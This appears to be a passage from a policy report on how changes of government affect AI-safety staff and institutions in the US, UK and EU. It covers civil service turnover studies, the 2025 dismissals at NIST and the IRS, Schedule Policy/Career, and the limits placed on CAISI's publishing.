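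Democrats made up more than 80 per cent of political appointees under Clinton and Obama and about 30 per cent under Bush and Trump. Their share of career staff stayed close to half throughout. Career departures did not jump around any of the three presidential handovers in the period, and Democrats and Republicans left at similar rates. The one exception Spenkuch and colleagues report is the Environmental Protection Agency, where departures rose as Trump took over from Obama.

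Most of the apparent conflict between the two studies over career staff comes from whom they counted. Senior executives make up less than 1 per cent of the civil service, so an extra 110 departures among them would not be visible in a chart of the whole workforce. Both studies found stability below the senior executive level.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Bolton and colleagues compared agencies and years, while Spenkuch and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans. If a new administration shuts out an agency's whole senior staff, executives of both parties may leave, and their departures will not show up as a partisan cycle. Spenkuch and colleagues also found signs of politics in who became a senior executive. New career executives were 6.4 per cent more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president and 11.6 per cent more likely to be Republicans under a Republican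 one. Spenkuch and colleagues also cite a survey of 821 senior executives, in which those who opposed Trump were more likely to leave after the 2016 election.

The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Experts rated it as very conservative, which would make it mismatched under a Democratic president, but the voter records show that it employs many Democrats, who would be out of step with a Republican one.

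The drawback of this stability is that officials who disagree with the president stay in their jobs. Spenkuch and colleagues measured the effect among about 7,200 procurement officers, who buy services and building work for the government. They compared each officer's contracts from years when the officer's party held the White House with those from years when it did not. When the other party was in power, cost overruns were higher by about 1 per cent of a contract's initial value, an 8 per cent increase on the average overrun. The type and size of the contracts did not explain the difference. Surveys of civil servants suggested that it came from lower motivation.

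The 2021 paper found no effect on delays, but the published version, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), reports longer delays as well. Neither version shows that the government would do better without job protection, and Spenkuch and colleagues warn against that reading. An AI evaluator who dislikes the president might also work a little less hard. But if an extra 1 per cent on a contract is a fair guide to the size of the problem, losing the evaluator would usually do much more harm.

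Most technical AI staff are not senior executives. Both studies suggest that a career AI engineer could expect to keep working through a change of president, and would be more likely to leave for better pay. However, the newer dataset ends in 2019.

### Why new AI staff were exposed in 2025

Both studies mainly describe people who chose to leave. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of people, starting with those who had the least protection.

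The AI Talent Surge did most of its hiring in 2024, so many of its recruits were still in their probationary year when President Trump took office. Others held fixed-term posts.

For some staff the risk lasted longer. On 20 January 2025 OPM issued a directive asserting that people in the excepted service, which covers jobs filled without the usual competition, must serve two years on probation. The National Science Foundation then reclassified employees who had been promised one year in their contracts, according to a letter from Representative Don Beyer that AIP reported. Many fast-track hiring authorities for AI specialists place them in the excepted service, so faster hiring can mean a longer period without protection. If OPM applies the same rule to Tech Force, its recruits could spend their entire two-year terms on probation.

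The best account of what happened to the Talent Surge is Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (TIME, April 2025). It reported that most of the recruits had gone, according to several former officials. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had dismissed many of them along with thousands of other probationary and term employees. Others lost their jobs when DOGE took over the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team, or abolished 18F, another government technology office.

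Angelica Quirarte, who helped hire about 250 AI experts for the Biden administration, estimated that about 10 per cent of them, or roughly 25 people, remained. This is not an official count, and she may not have known where everyone ended up because she resigned 23 days into the new administration. Still, the other former officials agreed that most had left. The White House did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

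The administration still wanted AI expertise. On 3 April, soon after the dismissals, its budget director told agencies to recruit people who had designed and run AI systems. Deirdre Mulligan, who had led the White House's national AI office under Biden, predicted that many people would "think twice" about government work after seeing how it had treated their predecessors. Tech Force has since hired hundreds of technologists, so the dismissals did not put everyone off. But it recruits mostly people early in their careers, who give up less to join than a senior researcher would.

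Few Talent Surge recruits worked on AI risk. Bennett describes projects to cut waiting times at the Social Security Administration, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. Events at NIST matter more for AI risk.

### NIST's recent recruits

In February 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST looked likely to lose most of its staff. News outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, starting with probationary staff. The institute was about a year old and most of its employees were probationary, so Fortune (2025) warned that the cuts might end it.

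NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, far fewer than expected. It had hired 42 of them under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds American chip manufacturing and let NIST recruit specialists for the work, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). Axios (2025) reported that none of the 73 were technical staff, so NIST seems to have kept its testers, including Paul Christiano.

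The slower losses at NIST were much larger. More than 700 people left during 2025, and the agency shrank by 17 per cent, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). The whole federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10 per cent. Only about 80 of those who left NIST took the administration's deferred resignation offer, which paid people for some months after they agreed to quit, and official data show no completed layoffs there. Even counting the 73 dismissals, more than 500 people must have left in other ways, such as ordinary resignation, retirement or the end of a term.

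It is hard to say how many of the 500 would have left anyway, but it may matter more that NIST could not replace them. The administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, and new staff made up no more than 2 per cent of the workforce at any of the science agencies Zhang examined. Even ordinary retirements, which in most years would open posts for other people, became permanent losses.

Kevin Stine, who runs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said his laboratory had lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The loss was nearly a quarter of its staff. One of the laboratory's programmes checks whether the encryption in commercial products meets government standards, and its manager said the backlog would be much shorter if the programme had not lost people. Like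 AI model testing, this work depends on specialists who read a company's technical evidence and decide whether to trust it.

A court eventually ruled the government-wide dismissals of probationary employees illegal but did not order agencies to reinstate everyone. Agencies dismissed and reinstated some employees more than once, and some people did not return to work until December. Few AI specialists would need to wait that long for another job. The ruling may protect future recruits better than it protected those already dismissed.

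### The tax agency's AI staff

The most detailed official account of lost AI staff is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examined how the 2025 cuts affected the people behind AI projects at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS uses AI to select tax returns for audit, detect fraud and answer taxpayers' questions. Its list of AI projects grew from 10 in 2022 to 126 in June 2025.

Between January and May 2025 the IRS's research and analytics group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or as part of a wider job, about 10 per cent of the group's total staff. Some retired or took deferred resignation. The IRS dismissed others who were on probation and put some on long-term leave. Most of the 63 had been designing, building or overseeing AI systems. The team that checked whether the agency was using AI responsibly lost more than three-quarters of its people, including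 contractors.

The cuts also reached a separate team under the agency's chief technology officer, which had supported 11 AI projects in January. By May, half its staff had left, two contracts for extra staff had lapsed, and the agency had paused or suspended support for 10 of the projects. The IRS had put the head of AI in its technology department on leave, and three directors of groups closely involved in AI had resigned.

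The IRS later rehired some of the probationary employees, but it moved many of them, along with other AI staff, to different work because so many of their colleagues had left. In the personnel records Bolton and colleagues used, someone who changed jobs within the agency would count as having stayed, even though the IRS had lost much of the work it hired that person to do.

The agency had few ways to recover. A hiring freeze stopped it from using its direct-hire authority for data scientists, and a government-wide rule allowed only one new employee for every four who left. At the time of GAO's review, the agency had not identified the AI skills it lacked or made a plan to get them. It agreed with GAO's recommendation to do both.

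The IRS was an extreme case even for 2025. Its chief information officer said it lost about 40 per cent of its technology staff and about 80 per cent of its executives that year (GovExec 2026). The earlier transitions that Bolton and colleagues studied raised executive departures by less than two percentage points. Many of those who left in 2025 had passed probation, so career status did not guarantee that they would stay. Since June 2026, Schedule Policy/Career has also removed some protections from officials who influence policy.

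### Britain's two-year posts

An American administration had to act to remove its AI staff, but many of Britain's will leave unless someone intervenes, because their appointments end automatically.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* names 15 people whom AISI appointed by exception and reported between April and October 2025. All 15 were temporary appointments of 24 months. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several research engineers. The list covers only people whose salary or grade put them at director level or above, so it leaves out most of AISI's recruits, who earn less.

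If these appointments began about when AISI reported them, they will end between roughly April and October 2027. That is soon for a head of testing, who needs time to build a team and learn how the AI companies work. A government that wanted a smaller institute could let the posts expire without dismissing anyone. Because two-year posts end well within a five-year Parliament, each new government will have a chance to do this with most of its predecessor's experts.

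A temporary recruit can stay by winning a permanent job through open competition, and AISI advertises some research posts on that basis. The Civil Service Commission also lists "conversion to permanency" of suitable candidates among its ten exceptions, which suggests that a department can sometimes keep a temporary recruit without a new competition. The number of AISI staff who have become permanent does not appear to be public. The published list of appointments records only arrivals, so it doesn't show who left after two years.

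The Civil Service Commission defends time limits because some needs are short-lived, such as the need for extra statisticians for the census every ten years. But its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* describes AI as a field where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit", and a time limit does not solve that problem. If the skills are still scarce after two years, the department will have to compete for them again, possibly against an AI company that has seen the same person's work.

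Permanent officials do not always stay in one post either. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, has long criticised how often British civil servants change jobs. Officials who stay in the same grade usually get only small pay rises, so the surest way to earn more is to apply for a different post, often in another policy area. Someone who has spent two years learning about AI may then move to housing or transport elsewhere in the civil service, and the AI team has to train a replacement.

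AISI's talent allowance probably reduces this pressure, because specialists there can earn more without being promoted into management. But it can't match what AI companies pay.

### Three prime ministers

Elections have so far done little damage to AISI. It began under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, and Labour won the general election in July 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) appointed 13 people by exception that month and three in August, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The department called the number typical and said that many of its recent appointments by exception were technical staff for AISI. It therefore seems to have kept recruiting for the institute through the change of government.

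The British and American institutes were both new, and most people at both had little job protection. British ministers could have let the temporary posts lapse and closed their institute, which had no law of its own to protect it, but they chose to keep it. That choice explains more of the contrast with Washington than any difference in employment rules, and a later government might choose differently.

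Jade Leung helped to set up AISI, became its chief technology officer and was also advising Keir Starmer on AI by the autumn of 2025. She kept both jobs when Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer as prime minister. She left them for personal reasons in September 2026, and there is no sign that the change of prime minister had anything to do with it.

The government kept part of her time by making her AISI's vice-chair, and she also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office. The vice-chair role lets the government keep some of her knowledge of the institute and its dealings with AI companies, but doesn't give it someone to run the technical work each day.

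### Six years in Brussels

EU contract agents can stay for up to six years, longer than a single term in Britain or at CAISI, but only if the Commission renews their first one-year contract.

The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the AI Office in two rounds in 2024, according to Transformer. None of them is close to the limit yet. A specialist who wants a permanent post in the EU civil service normally has to pass an open competition, and an engineer who has spent six years examining AI models could fail a test designed for generalists. There seems to be no public count of AI Office staff who have moved into permanent posts.

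For now, pay and better offers elsewhere are the main threats. Transformer used public LinkedIn posts to find the two people who left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, so it would have missed anyone who didn't announce their move, and the true number of departures is probably higher. Two people is a small share of more than 125, and both still work on AI safety for a European government. But the AI Office can't easily replace someone who knows how to use its legal powers over AI companies. It has also gained people, including a recruit from Google.

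Nobody yet knows how the AI Office would fare under hostile political leaders. A new Commission began work in December 2024, a few months after the AI Office opened, but Ursula von der Leyen remained its president. The next Commission is due in late 2029, and the specialists hired in 2024 will begin to reach their six-year limit in 2030. The new commissioners could therefore lose many of the office's most experienced technical staff within months of arriving, even if they remove no one.

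## Should career officials be easier to dismiss?

A government can let an expert's fixed-term contract run out, but American career officials have had some legal protection against arbitrary dismissal for more than a century. Schedule Policy/Career removes much of that protection for officials who influence policy. Agencies still hire these officials on merit and expect them to stay when the president changes, but can now dismiss them at will. Few AI testers seem to be affected so far. The change still matters for AI policy because it can affect whether officials will spend years learning a difficult subject and whether they will tell a superior something unwelcome.

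### From 50,000 posts to 8,000

President Trump first created a category of career posts with weaker protection against dismissal, Schedule F, in October 2020, and President Biden revoked it in 2021. In 2024 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) guaranteed an appeal to anyone moved into such a category against their will. Trump restored the category as Schedule Policy/Career on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and told agencies to propose posts for it. OPM published a draft rule that April and received more than 40,000 comments, 94 per cent of them opposed, according to Bednar's *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). The final rule came out in February 2026, took effect on 9 March and repealed the 2024 guarantee. OPM estimated that about 50,000 posts might qualify.

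The rule itself moved nobody, because it left the choice of posts to the president. On 3 June Trump signed an order that moved about 8,000 people in more than 4,800 positions at 54 agencies. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, told reporters that 97 per cent of them were at or above the top grade of the ordinary pay scale. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures, because the order's appendix lists job titles and internal codes, and several people can share one code (Defense One, 2026). The order roughly tripled the number of people the government can dismiss at will, since there were already about 4,000 political appointees, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026).

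Agencies used the category unevenly. The White House budget office put in 137 positions from a staff of 518, while the Department of Agriculture put in 81 from a staff of more than 74,000. Bednar, a law professor, found that many of the posts deal with procurement, personnel and budgets and have little to do with making policy. Others belong to scientists, including epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *How the return of the spoils system could reshape U.S. federal science* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) cites an estimate by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that the order could affect up to 816 people who support federal science.

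The list may grow. In June the administration did not rule out adding more posts, according to WXXI News. Bednar suspects that the administration started with supervisors because judges would more readily accept their inclusion, and that it will add less obvious posts if it wins in court. He is guessing at motives, but Wagner (2026) reports in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* that by August agencies had begun advertising jobs as already in the category or planned for it.

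### What an official loses

Officials in the category lose the rights to written notice, to reply and to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the independent body that hears dismissal cases. Their agency no longer has to give poor performers a formal chance to improve. Unlike political appointees, they can still qualify for severance pay, unless the agency states in writing that it dismissed them for poor performance or misconduct.

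Some protections remain on paper. In *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule* (Kupor, 2026), OPM told agencies not to discriminate by party, punish whistleblowers or demand a pledge of loyalty to the president. But the statute that bans these practices excludes policy-influencing posts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains, so the ban rests on the president's order and each agency's own rules. Agencies also now investigate these officials' whistleblower complaints themselves, which an independent office used to do. An official who thinks a superior suppressed a safety finding would have to complain to the superior's own agency.

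OPM's assurance about loyalty is harder to accept because the agency asked job applicants how they would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. More than 70,000 federal job advertisements included that question, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the question because it probably violated applicants' freedom of speech, but he did not stop agencies from using the answers they already had.

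### Are AI posts on the list?

The appendix to the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) lists four position codes for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, all for policy advisers or their supervisors. The entry does not mention CAISI or divide NIST into units, so one of those advisers might work on AI, but the people who examine models appear to have kept whatever protection they had.

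The order reached much further into the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The positions it covers there include export policy analysts, their supervisors, several senior advisers and a director of technology. These are the career staff one would expect to advise on whether to restrict an AI chip or a model, as with Anthropic in June. Lutnick could already overrule them, and now his department can also dismiss them without giving a reason.

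The list also includes several posts with AI in their titles, such as the chief data and AI officers of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and of the Pentagon's school system, and the head of a digital and AI office at the Defense Logistics Agency. The Pentagon's main AI office has one post on the list, a "special projects lead". FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* also reports several chief information officers and their deputies on the list. Most of these people decide how their own agencies use AI and have no say over what AI companies may release.

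A later order could make the testers easier to dismiss. OPM's instructions have treated even "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished policy proposals as a sign that a post influences policy. By that standard, the social scientist whom CAISI wanted to deliver voluntary guidelines for AI labs would probably hold such a post, and an engineer whose test results inform the guidelines might too.

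### Where the lawsuits stand

The National Treasury Employees Union sued on the day Trump restored the category. The court paused the case until the president named the posts, which he did in June. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and four unions are suing in Maryland, and the American Federation of Government Employees and the Government Accountability Project have also brought cases. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the category itself.

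Much depends on how to read the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which withholds the usual dismissal protections from posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character". In 2024 the Office of Personnel Management took this phrase to describe political appointees. The Trump administration thinks it also covers career staff, and that Congress left these posts unprotected on purpose. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, which might have helped the unions challenge the administration's reading. But the Congressional Research Service is unsure whether that ruling applies to a reading by the president.

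A legal challenge that succeeded in the 1980s may fail this time because the president, not OPM, chooses the posts. In the earlier case, a federal appeals court rejected an OPM attempt to move jobs out of the competitive service because the agency had not justified it. The law under which courts review an agency's reasons does not apply to the president. Unions can still argue that a protected job is a form of property, which the government may not take away without a hearing. Bednar expects lower courts to be more receptive to such arguments than the Supreme Court.

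A separate set of cases could make Schedule Policy/Career almost irrelevant. The administration has dismissed some protected employees by claiming that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, allows this regardless of civil service laws. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reports that in October Judge Jesse Furman rejected this argument, which he thought would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system", and that in December another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge go ahead. If the Supreme Court eventually sides with the administration, the administration could dismiss any career official at will, including the AI testers whom the June order left alone. If it loses, it will rely more on Schedule Policy/Career to make officials easier to dismiss.

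Congress could settle the matter by defining the disputed phrase or by limiting the president's power to reclassify posts, as the pending Saving the Civil Service Act would. Otherwise a later president can abolish the category by executive order, as Biden did.

### Fewer career executives, more appointees

Schedule Policy/Career is part of a larger shift towards political control. The Partnership for Public Service finds that the number of career senior executives has fallen by about 30 per cent in Trump's second term. In July 2026, 5,758 remained, which would imply a little over 8,000 at the start of the term. Schedule Policy/Career does not include the Senior Executive Service, so it cannot have caused these losses directly. The Partnership also reports a record number of appointees in political posts that do not need Senate approval.

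The government has also let political appointees become chief information officers, a post many agencies had reserved for career executives. In February 2025 OPM asked those agencies to lift the restriction, arguing that the job now involves contested policy choices as well as technical management. The argument has some merit, since a chief information officer may decide whether an agency uses AI to process benefit claims. But the same person is responsible for security, and an appointee will usually leave with the administration, often before large computer projects are finished.

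Science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, according to a Partnership estimate that AIP reported. That makes each remaining career expert harder to replace, and dismissing one does more damage than it would have in 2024.

### The case for easier dismissal

A president has about 4,000 appointees to direct some two million civil servants. Reformers argue that if the senior officials just below the appointees disagree with a policy, they can delay it, water it down or wait for the next election, and voters cannot remove them. Kupor accepts that officials may hold any political views, as long as those views don't stop them from carrying out lawful instructions. OPM expects the rule to help agencies remove people who bring partisanship into their work.

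The June order relies mostly on evidence that dismissal is difficult. Barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a serious underperformer. Two-thirds of senior executives say their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss managers who perform badly. These are opinions, and supervisors who have never tried to dismiss anyone may overestimate the difficulty. But given the notice periods and appeals involved, they are unlikely to be entirely wrong.

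But these figures cover laziness and misconduct, not political resistance. A shorter notice period or faster appeals would address laziness and misconduct without abolishing independent review. The evidence on political resistance is more limited. Procurement officers had slightly larger cost overruns when a party other than their own held the White House, but this seems to have been because they were less motivated, and the threat of dismissal is a poor way to fix that.

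### Neutral and responsive competence

Scholars usually discuss this disagreement in terms that come from two political scientists. One of those terms is "neutral competence," which Hugh Heclo wrote about in a 1975 essay on the president's budget office. In Heclo's sense, a neutrally competent official gives each political leader full cooperation and an honest, independent judgement, and is uncommitted enough to do the same for the next leader. Such officials can have opinions, and arguing with the boss in private is part of their job, but Heclo did not claim that they know the public interest better than politicians do.

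Terry Moe, who defends political appointment because the president is accountable to voters, answered in 1985 that presidents need "responsive competence", meaning skill that serves their own goals. They have a few years to produce results, and a budget office that gives excellent advice to anyone may be of limited use to them. Moe therefore expected every president, whatever their party or character, to put loyal people in important posts and move decisions into the White House.

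In public, Kupor describes something close to Heclo's ideal, with officials who are hired on merit, free to hold their own views and willing to carry out lawful orders. His critics want the same kind of official, but they disagree with him about who should decide whether an official who objected was giving advice or obstructing policy. The agency used to have to prove its case to an outside board, but the new rules let the superior whom the official contradicted decide alone.

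Job protection matters particularly for AI testing, because the value of testing lies in findings that somebody will dislike. Suppose a White House is eager to see an American model released, and an analyst finds that it gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. Or suppose officials have already decided that a company they distrust has released a dangerous model, and the analyst thinks the flaw is minor. In both cases, an analyst who could be fired next week has a reason to shift the report toward what officials want to hear. This can happen without anyone being dismissed, which makes the effect very hard to measure.

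### Why learn a hard subject?

Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why officials would acquire expertise, whereas the dispute over candour is about what they do with it. Their mathematical model divides officials into "slackers", who care about pay and effort, and "zealots", who also care about policy. Learning a subject takes effort and, in the model, is useful only inside government, so it cannot help an official get a better-paid job elsewhere. Since civil service pay barely depends on expertise, slackers don't make the effort. Zealots do, but only if they expect to stay long enough to use what they learn and the legislature gives them some discretion over policy.

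In a simplified example with invented numbers, an official can spend a year and 10 units of effort learning to judge AI evaluations. Using that knowledge to improve policy is then worth 3 units to the official for each of the next five years they remain in the job. An official certain to stay would gain 15 units for 10 units of effort, but the expected gain shrinks as the chance of staying falls.

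| Chance of keeping the job each year | Expected years of using the knowledge | Expected gain | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 15.0 | Yes |
| 95% | 4.3 | 12.9 | Yes |
| 87% | 3.4 | 10.1 | Barely |
| 75% | 2.3 | 6.9 | No |

The 95 per cent row is close to the annual rate at which American officials on the upper ordinary grades stayed in their jobs between 1988 and 2011. The 75 per cent row is close to the share of staff that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory kept in its recent bad year, though it applies only to an official who expects every year to be that bad. Discretion matters as much as job security. If superiors ignore half of the official's advice, each year is worth only 1.5 units, and even someone certain to stay would gain only 7.5 units from learning, too little to make it worthwhile.

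By the same arithmetic, a two-year post is worse than an insecure career job. A recruit who spent the first year learning would have one year left, worth at most 3 units. A government that relies on two-year posts has to hire people who already know the subject, as AISI does.

The assumption that knowledge is useless outside government fits AI badly. If the official in the 75 per cent row could use the same knowledge at an AI company, where it would be worth 1.5 units a year, the expected gain would rise to about 10.9, and learning would be worthwhile again. Officials with insecure jobs therefore still have good reason to study machine learning, but much less reason to learn what only the government can use, such as how to apply export law to a model or how to combine a test result with secret intelligence. Under at-will dismissal, officials might keep their marketable skills while the agency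 gradually lost the knowledge that made those skills useful to it.

Gailmard and Patty's model only partly supports the defenders of job security. In the model, the officials who become experts are those with strong policy views, so the legislature must accept some bias to get expertise. Gailmard and Patty conclude that officials' own incentives rule out neutral competence. Reformers could reasonably cite this as a reason to suspect career AI specialists of bias, since many of them joined government because they already worried about the technology.

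Mark Richardson's *Politicization and Expertise* (2019) tested related ideas with a survey of federal executives. Where career officials and appointees disagreed about policy, greater political control was associated with career officials having less influence and being less willing to stay and to invest in expertise. The survey relies on self-reports, and the association could also arise because agencies already losing good people attract more political control. The survey also predates the dismissals of 2025. But it suggests that the model describes a real effect, and that the loss is concentrated among officials who disagree with their leaders, who are also the most likely to give unwelcome advice.

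### Britain's dispute over friendly outsiders

British ministers have no equivalent of Schedule Policy/Career, though they can sometimes push out an official they dislike. In September 2022, a new chancellor removed the Treasury's top civil servant, Tom Scholar, within days of taking office. Such cases are rare. The larger British dispute, in 2024, was about whom ministers could bring in.

Labour won the general election that July, and within weeks newspapers reported that departments had used exceptions to open competition to give civil service posts to people with Labour links. Ian Corfield, a banker who had given money to Labour politicians, including the new chancellor, became a director at the Treasury. Jess Sargeant, from Labour Together, a think tank close to the party, joined the Cabinet Office. Emily Middleton became a director general at the Department for Science, Innovation and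 Technology, which runs AISI. She had previously worked on loan for Peter Kyle, the department's new minister. The Conservatives accused the government of cronyism. Ministers replied that they needed outside expertise and that their predecessors had used the same exceptions. Corfield gave up his paid post in August and became an unpaid adviser.

The rules on exceptions do not bar donors or party workers, and they did little to reveal such links. The Treasury reportedly did not mention Corfield's donations when it asked the Civil Service Commission to approve his appointment, and the Commission had no general duty to look for them. The Commission's review later that year was largely favourable, but it covered only the exceptions below director level that departments can make on their own, so it did not examine the Corfield and Middleton appointments.

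A harsher verdict could have hurt AISI, which was using the same exception to hire engineers in the same department at the time. The Commission instead kept the exception available. It could reduce the risk of favouritism, with little effect on AI hiring, by requiring departments to disclose a candidate's recent donations and party work in every request, since few machine-learning researchers would have anything to declare.

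## What happens to AI risk policy when the government changes?

A new government can keep its AI specialists and still change what they do by rewriting their instructions, cutting or increasing their budget, or stopping them from publishing. The United States, Britain and the EU have all had a change of leadership since they began to build AI bodies, and these changes affected their AI risk policies quite differently.

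### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its toughest provision, which relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department and share the results of their safety tests. Few if any models had reached that threshold at the time. A president can revoke an executive order, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal this one. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and undo whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

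Commerce had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the required reports routine, but it had not finalized the regulation when Biden left office. A final regulation would have taken longer to repeal, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons first.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute survived the repeal of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Commerce Department had created the institute by its own decision, and the institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, so neither depended on the order. By then the work of NIST, its parent agency, included joint model tests with the British institute, draft guidance for developers and an international network of similar bodies. All of this depended on the commerce secretary's continued support.

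### CAISI's new instructions

Under Biden, the AI Safety Institute's mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of tasks. He complained that censorship and regulation had long been imposed in the name of national security, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

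Individual rights and public safety disappeared from the list. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses rival countries' AI systems, looks for back doors in them, and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That last task fits poorly with the others, because the office that tests American companies' models now also has to argue against foreign rules that would bind those companies.

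Much of the work still carried over. NIST (2025) told its outside advisers in June that the centre would stay inside NIST. The Commerce announcement, as summarised by SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. Biden had used nearly the same phrase for the institute in a national security memorandum of October 2024. According to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, saw the core mission continuing under a new name and credited support from both parties.

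The second renaming changed even less. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI got its present name soon afterwards. CAISI's listed tasks are nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order as the start of a new era. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* attributed the order to the technology's poor public image and reported that it exempts old documents and wording fixed by statute.

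CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund brings this year's total to about $15 million, Transformer reports. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the centre could use more. The month before, the House science committee had voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Despite support from both parties and Kratsios, CAISI still had neither a statute nor the extra money as of early December 2026.

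### What CAISI may publish

The sharpest change in American policy came in the second year of Trump's term, when no election was near. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test new models before release. Within a week the announcement was gone from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprinted a Wall Street Journal report.

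Trump signed that order on 2 June. It asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. It also tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. Some officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI already did. A national security memorandum from the same week named the officials responsible for AI threats and left CAISI out.

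Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) accepted that the National Security Agency had expertise the country needed, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because its reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

Publication partly resumed. CAISI finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released it nine days later. It judged the model about as capable overall as an American one from December 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The same month, CAISI and AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on another Chinese model. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*,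 in October the company Scale AI released 600 chemistry questions, developed with CAISI under a partnership announced in February 2025, that test how much a model would help someone with dangerous work. On 24 November, CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

The Associated Press overstated somewhat when it wrote on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the two model assessments that followed the June instruction are both about Chinese models, and no comparable report on an American model seems to have appeared. The public can still learn from its government how dangerous a Chinese model is, but for an American model it has to rely on the company, private evaluators the company chooses, or the British government.

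Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models have narrowed, and a policy Trump set himself lapsed in less than a year. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". In August 2026 Khanna asked Lutnick why the centre had reportedly dropped that subject from its latest evaluations, and the key findings on GLM-5.2 cover only capabilities and safeguards.

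Two further changes leave CAISI's findings more exposed to pressure. In August the Commerce Department removed the explicit ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, which covers NIST, according to a letter from the Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden (2026). The reported plan to put three senior CAISI officials under White House direction followed in October, and two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. No law prevented either arrangement, since none specifies whom CAISI answers to. No evidence has come out that anyone has altered a CAISI result.

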